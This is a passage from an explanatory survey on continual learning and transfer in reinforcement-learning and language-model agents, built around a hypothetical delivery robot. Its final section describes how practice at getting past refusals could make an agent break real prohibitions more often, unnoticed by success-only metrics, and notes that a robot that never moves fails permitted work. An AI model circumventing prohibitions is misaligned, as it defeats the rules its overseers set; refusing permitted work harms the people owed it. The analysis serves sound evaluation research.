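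Forecasts also differ. According to Transformer, Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck that won't be solved within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei's remark doesn't include a date, and Douglas's doesn't define "satisfying". Someone who accepts a good system of notes as a solution might say Douglas is already right, while Patel would want the lessons in the weights.

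### Updating the weights during use

Some methods change only a small part of the system. Titans, which Google Research introduced in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its weights in response to surprising inputs while the main model stays frozen. Operators can also train a separate LoRA correction for each building, which would keep the lesson about door 7 from affecting the other 99 buildings. Transformer notes that such corrections suit small changes better than large new skills.

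TT-SI, a 2026 method that Li and colleagues describe briefly, picks out cases where the agent is uncertain, generates training examples from them and fine-tunes the agent during use. This could work well for an unfamiliar kind of form. It is less suited to a rule the agent is confidently wrong about, because only uncertainty triggers the training. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as an agent that adapts from its own accumulated experience, keeps its earlier abilities and carries what it learns into future tasks.

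To judge such a method, an operator needs to know both what the agent gains on the new task and what it loses on the old ones. Suppose an update raises the robot's success rate from 50% to 90% on the 5% of trips that involve a new rule, and lowers it by 3 percentage points on all the others. The overall change is

0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 3 = −0.85 points,

so the robot gets worse even though the update did what the operator wanted. A test on the new rule alone would make it look like a great success. None of the results above from Learn2Play Bench, AgentCL, Continual Learning Bench or Continual Learning Exam include updates to the weights, so they can't show whether a method of this kind would beat a good set of notes.

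Frozen weights also protect the operator. As Transformer points out, if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could gradually make it forget its original training. Someone could also do damage by adding a false note to the robot's log, but an operator can find and delete the note.

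## What carries over from training to constraints never seen before?

A note about door 7 helps only in the building where the robot wrote it. Suppose the operator moves the robot to another building, where using the same door twice in one trip incurs a fine. The robot has never encountered a rule like this, and its log contains nothing about it, but its training may still help. The robot can already steer, read its bills and plan a route, and it may have learned to test one explanation at a time. Researchers use the term "transfer" for the effect of earlier training on a new task.

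### A better start, faster learning and a higher finish

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes three measures of transfer, each of which compares an agent with earlier training to one that starts from scratch. Jumpstart is the difference in their performance before either has practised the new task. Time to threshold is how much sooner the experienced agent reaches a chosen level of performance. Asymptotic performance compares the levels at which the two agents settle.

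The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for five robots practising under the same new rule.

| Robot | No practice | 100 trips | 200 trips | 300 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Robot A starts 30 points ahead of the untrained robot, but it reaches 70% no sooner and finishes at the same level. Robot B has no head start, but it reaches 70% after 100 trips instead of 300. Robot C shows no benefit until late in practice, then finishes 15 points higher. Robot D starts lower and learns more slowly than the untrained robot. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) calls this negative transfer, where knowledge from earlier tasks impairs performance on the current one.

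The choice of threshold can change the conclusion. At 70%, robot A seems to have gained no speed, but at 40% it appears to be the fastest learner in the table because it passes the threshold before its first trip. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a threshold close to the best possible performance mostly measures mastery of the new task, while a low one mostly measures generalisation. It also warns that judging a method from one viewpoint can bias the result.

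All three measures can also leave out the earlier training. If robot B trained for 10,000 trips and saves 200 trips on each new rule, it has to meet 50 new rules before its savings match the trips it trained for. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* calls it weak transfer when researchers leave out the earlier training, and strong transfer when they count it.

Robot B has a counterpart among language-model agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five coding agents streams of related machine-learning research tasks and compared runs that kept earlier experience with runs that started afresh. Within a fixed budget, experience helped all five agents find strong solutions sooner on average, but it didn't consistently improve their final results. When the agents were given relevant insights directly, they started from different points and searched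 differently, but their final results still didn't consistently improve.

### When knowing the old building is a disadvantage

The Q-learning robot was fined six times at door 7 because it had learned to value the door at 0.9. A new robot might value both lobby exits at 0.5. It would then be fined at most once, because one fine, with the same learning rate of 0.1, would lower its estimate for door 7 to 0.45 and make it switch to the other exit.

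The newcomer will still make fewer deliveries that week, because it hasn't learned where the mail room is. Earlier training can therefore give positive transfer for the building as a whole but negative transfer for the one door whose rule has changed. An average over all trips would hide the negative transfer.

Language models can form such habits too. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) measures how often a model given a different version of a task still chooses the action that suited an earlier one. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate GPT-5.4 from demonstrations that restated the task before every action. Even so, it chose the old actions increasingly often between training steps 20 and 800 in all three environments, and it paid less attention to the task description.

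An agent can pick up a similar habit without any change to its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments, including code repositories and databases. When the agent kept its earlier experience in context, it needed fewer lookups to find its way around, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its result. An agent that skips those checks will do well only until a rule changes. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO helped restore both checks while keeping the number of lookups low.

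### How many levels are enough?

The classical evidence on transfer comes from games and robot arms. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, the sixteen games from which Ghosh and colleagues took their mazes. A program generates each level from a random number, which can change the layout, appearance and starting positions. In the standard test, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, or on 500 harder levels for 200 million. It then plays levels from the full range. After training on a few hundred levels, PPO still does significantly worse on the test levels than on its training levels in all sixteen games.

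A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose the green lamp above an unlocked door is misleading in 1% of buildings. The chance that a robot never meets such a building in N training buildings is

0.99ᴺ,

which is 61% for 50 buildings, 13% for 200 and less than 1% for 500. Meeting one exception may not be enough to break the habit, so the real requirement is probably higher. And if the lamp is right in every building that the generator can produce, no number of buildings will help, as with the coin in CoinRun.

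Procgen's unseen levels have new layouts and visuals, but the rules of each game stay the same. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that went further and evaluated entries using four additional games that the organisers had held back.

### Remembering old tasks without learning new ones faster

*Continual World* (2021) tested how much learning earlier robot tasks speeds up learning later ones, using a sequence of simulated manipulation tasks. Many methods of the time dealt fairly well with catastrophic forgetting but reduced forward transfer, the benefit that earlier tasks bring to later ones. They struggled to beat simple baselines on forward transfer. A method that protects old skills by holding the weights in place also makes new skills harder to learn.

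Later work has been more encouraging, though it often points to simple methods. *Task Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning in Praise of a Simple Baseline* tested an agent with a recurrent memory on tasks from the same collection, Meta-World. The agent outperformed other methods, which the paper attributes to its ability to infer quickly how a new task relates to earlier ones. *Forager* (2026) similarly found that methods for preventing loss of plasticity can help, but that letting the agent construct its own internal state helps most. Current agents still show clear limits in a variant of the Forager environment that produces new tasks endlessly.

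In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained robot models on one task after another with no special protection against forgetting, and this often outperformed more sophisticated methods. They attribute the stability to the combination of the large pretrained model, LoRA and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The result agrees with Mandi and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning kept up with meta-learning, and it suggests that some of the trouble in *Continual World* came from training small networks from scratch.

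Most of this evidence comes from short sequences of tasks. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, Boogaard and colleagues (2026) point out that most papers on continual reinforcement learning use only three to ten tasks, because longer sequences take too long to simulate on ordinary processors. An operator who changes one rule a week would exceed ten tasks in less than three months.

### A card game in which the king changes value

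For language models, much of the debate starts with an experiment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce correct example answers. Both methods started from the same model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, after some initial supervised training.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, a queen and two twos, the training rule gives 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule, the same sum comes to 27, so the model has to find another solution, such as 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2.

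In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly left". The table shows the percentage of card hands the model solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps it got right under the changed rules.

| Task under the changed rule | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
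|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse at all four tasks, and in navigation it almost destroyed an ability the model already had. A model that had memorised compass answers would fail this way. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, though the model still failed 85% of hands in the text version of the card game. The navigation scores measure accuracy per step, so the share of complete routes would be lower. If a route had ten independent steps, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete it about 43% of the time, compared with 12% at 80.8%.

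Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in one place and tested it on routes in others. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over here too, while what it learned through SFT carried over poorly.

But the prompt stated the new rule every time, so the model never had to notice that kings had changed value or work out what they were now worth. In the terms used for AGNI's terminal tasks, the prompt supplied the recognition and the diagnosis. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses a constraint it has been told about. It also measures only initial performance under the new rule, because the model did no further training under that rule.

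### Does reinforcement learning really generalise better?

The contrast between the two kinds of training is less general than the paper's title suggests. Chu and colleagues found that initial SFT was necessary because it stabilised the format of the model's answers. During reinforcement learning, the model could also read a checker's response and revise its answer, and it generalised better when allowed more revisions. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from practice in correcting mistakes.

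The training examples also affect what carries over. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained on a stronger model's answers matched or surpassed models trained with reinforcement learning. However, a stronger teacher doesn't always prevent the problem, since Qwen3-8B's habits persisted even when its teacher demonstrated the check it needed.

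Two studies trained agents with reinforcement learning in some environments and tested them in others, with different results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time. Most of them improved in environments they had not seen, even ones that required different background knowledge and actions, but some got worse. All improved much more in the environment they had trained in. How well they did in a new environment depended heavily on which one it was.

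In the preliminary experiments of *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores rose in the training environment but fell in unseen environments as training went on. The paper distinguishes new tasks within one domain from new domains, such as moving from shopping to mathematics, and notes that much of the evidence for generalisation comes from new tasks within one domain. Chu and colleagues' card game is an example, since only the value of three cards changed. The two studies used different environments and training runs, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that more training may not help an agent with an unfamiliar task, and may even make it perform worse.

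### Hidden rules that the training never contained

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unseen constraints. In its puzzle games, an agent must draw a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When the agent submits an invalid path, the game rejects it and highlights the cells that broke a rule, without naming the rule. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games and tested it on 17 others whose rules it had not trained on. The agent's notes disappear between games, so anything that carries over must be in the weights.

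The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people who also had to discover the rules. An agent that matches people on every level scores 100. A level solved in twice as many actions as people needed gets a quarter of the credit, and an unsolved level gets none. Training raised the model's score over the first five levels from 2.1 to 5.4. Over all twenty levels and five runs of each game, the number of solved levels rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700.

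Some of the training carried over, then, but not much. Ning and colleagues switched off the model's extended thinking both in training and in this test. With extended thinking at its highest setting, the untrained model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels, so training on hidden rules helped about as much as letting the model think for longer. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't improve at all under the same training.

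It is also unclear how much of the gain came from discovering rules. In a separate test, when the researchers put each game's true rules into the prompt, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, and general advice that contained no rules raised it to 9.1. Qwen struggled largely with drawing a valid path, even when given the rules. Training may have improved its path-drawing more than its ability to find rules.

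Tests outside the puzzles suggest that explanation is incomplete. The trained model gained 4.1 points on average across four other benchmarks that don't involve drawing paths. The clearest gains were in decoding unfamiliar ciphers (4.8 points) and choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses (2.3 points). Choosing such an experiment is much like choosing a route through half of the suspected doors, so the model may have learned a little about how to search. The gains on the other two benchmarks could be zero.

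Ning and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to attempts in which the model proposed a rule that survived to the end of a successful game, but this worked no better than crediting every step equally. A wrong rule can also survive, as the robot's belief about door 16 did when the robot tested it only in the morning.

### Training without tidying up

Training usually resets the environment before each attempt, but a deployed agent can't count on that. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training resets the environment less often. They fine-tuned pretrained robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on sixteen simulated tasks of the form "put the object on the receptacle", each lasting 80 steps. The simulator reset the scene once every task, every four tasks or every 32 tasks.

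| Scene reset | OpenVLA: success | SpatialVLA: success |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

With few resets, objects drifted apart until some fell off the table or ended up out of reach. The robot then earned no reward whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from. The arm also began each task wherever the last one had left it, whereas in pretraining it had usually started from a fixed position. Returning only the arm to that position raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every four tasks, and by 10 points with a reset every 32.

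The timing of resets also mattered. Keeping the long interval but also resetting the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. This remained the best approach when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. Training the robot to rearrange the objects itself did not help, because rearranging them was as hard to learn as the original tasks.

Wu and colleagues compared models trained for 2.9 million steps with a reset either before every task or after every four. The models trained with fewer resets did better with unfamiliar object positions and new sequences of tasks. Under frequent resets, objects always started in one of 16 places, whereas with fewer resets the robot practised on far more starting positions because objects stayed where it had left them. But every task still involved putting an object on a receptacle, and the physics stayed the same.

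Language-model agents also have to work with the results of their earlier actions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested an agent on chains of up to ten steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to an email. The browser was not reset between steps. Learning from earlier attempts raised the share of chains completed at every length, with both update methods in the study. Here too, the rules of the application stayed fixed.

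*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction for other tests with few or no resets. These tests measure whether an agent can learn and recover on its own, but they don't establish that it can keep adapting when its objective changes unannounced. Tests with two simulated walking robots come closest to that, since the target speed changes while the robots keep moving. They measure how well the robots adapt to recurring changes, but not separately whether the robots keep their earlier abilities.

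### Sorting the results by what changed

*Before We Adapt* (2026) separates an environment's rules, which it calls behavioural context, from how they appear in a particular place, such as its geometry and layout. If only the layout changes, an agent may be able to reuse what it knows. If some rules change, it has to adapt, and if the rules are entirely new, it has to acquire new knowledge without losing the old. The paper's experiment changes only the layout of a four-room grid.

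The table divides the changes more finely. A new value for the king belongs under "goal", because the model can still write the same equations but different ones now count as correct. Relative directions belong under "dynamics", because the model has to use a different set of actions to move.

| What changed | What carried over | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Reinforcement learning on black cards helped with red ones | Small colour changes ruined many Atari agents |
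| Layout | Untidy training helped robots with new object positions | PPO still had a large gap after 200–500 Procgen levels |
| Goal | Most agents improved in unseen environments, and training on hidden rules helped a little | Some agents got worse, and gains on hidden rules were small |
| Dynamics | Reinforcement learning with compass directions helped with relative ones | The prompt announced the change |
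| Permission | No direct measurement | In most tests, breaking a rule makes the agent fail or lowers its score |

Agents don't always need to be told that their dynamics have changed. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates knowledge of the task, such as which speed to reach, from knowledge of how to move a particular body. The system could reuse the same frozen task knowledge in robots with different bodies, though each body still needed its own motor training. A delivery robot built this way could keep what it had learned about deliveries when the operator fitted new wheels. The design doesn't help if what counts as a delivery changes instead.

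The type of change is also only part of the explanation. Chu and colleagues announced their new rules, and navigation improved by up to 11 points, while ordinary terminal practice raised Qwen3-8B's success on AGNI's unannounced changes by only four points. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison can't show how much the announcement helped. Researchers could measure this by running the card game twice, once with the new values in the prompt and once with only the checker's verdicts.

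### Nobody has measured transfer to a new prohibition

In *Witness*, an agent can't finish a level by breaking a rule, because the game rejects the path. In the card game, a wrong sum earns nothing. An agent rewarded only for success therefore has an incentive to discover these rules. A prohibition matters most when an agent could succeed by breaking it, and none of these experiments includes that case.

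Practice with stuck doors could also make the robot better at getting round real prohibitions. Suppose again that one refusal in five is a real prohibition. Before training, the robot gets round 60% of all refusals, so it breaks a rule in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of them. After practising in hundreds of buildings with stuck doors, it gets round 90% of refusals in a building it has never seen, and breaks a rule in 18%. A researcher who measured transfer only by deliveries would count this as progress and report a jumpstart of 30 points.

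To test transfer to new prohibitions, researchers could train a delivery robot in buildings where red signs forbid certain doors, then move it to a building where a sign forbids entering the canteen at lunchtime. The canteen would be open and offer a shortcut. A robot that had learned only to avoid doors with red signs would take the shortcut, while one that had learned to obey written rules would wait or go around. A robot that never left its charging station would break no rules, so the researchers would also have to count the permitted deliveries it failed to make.
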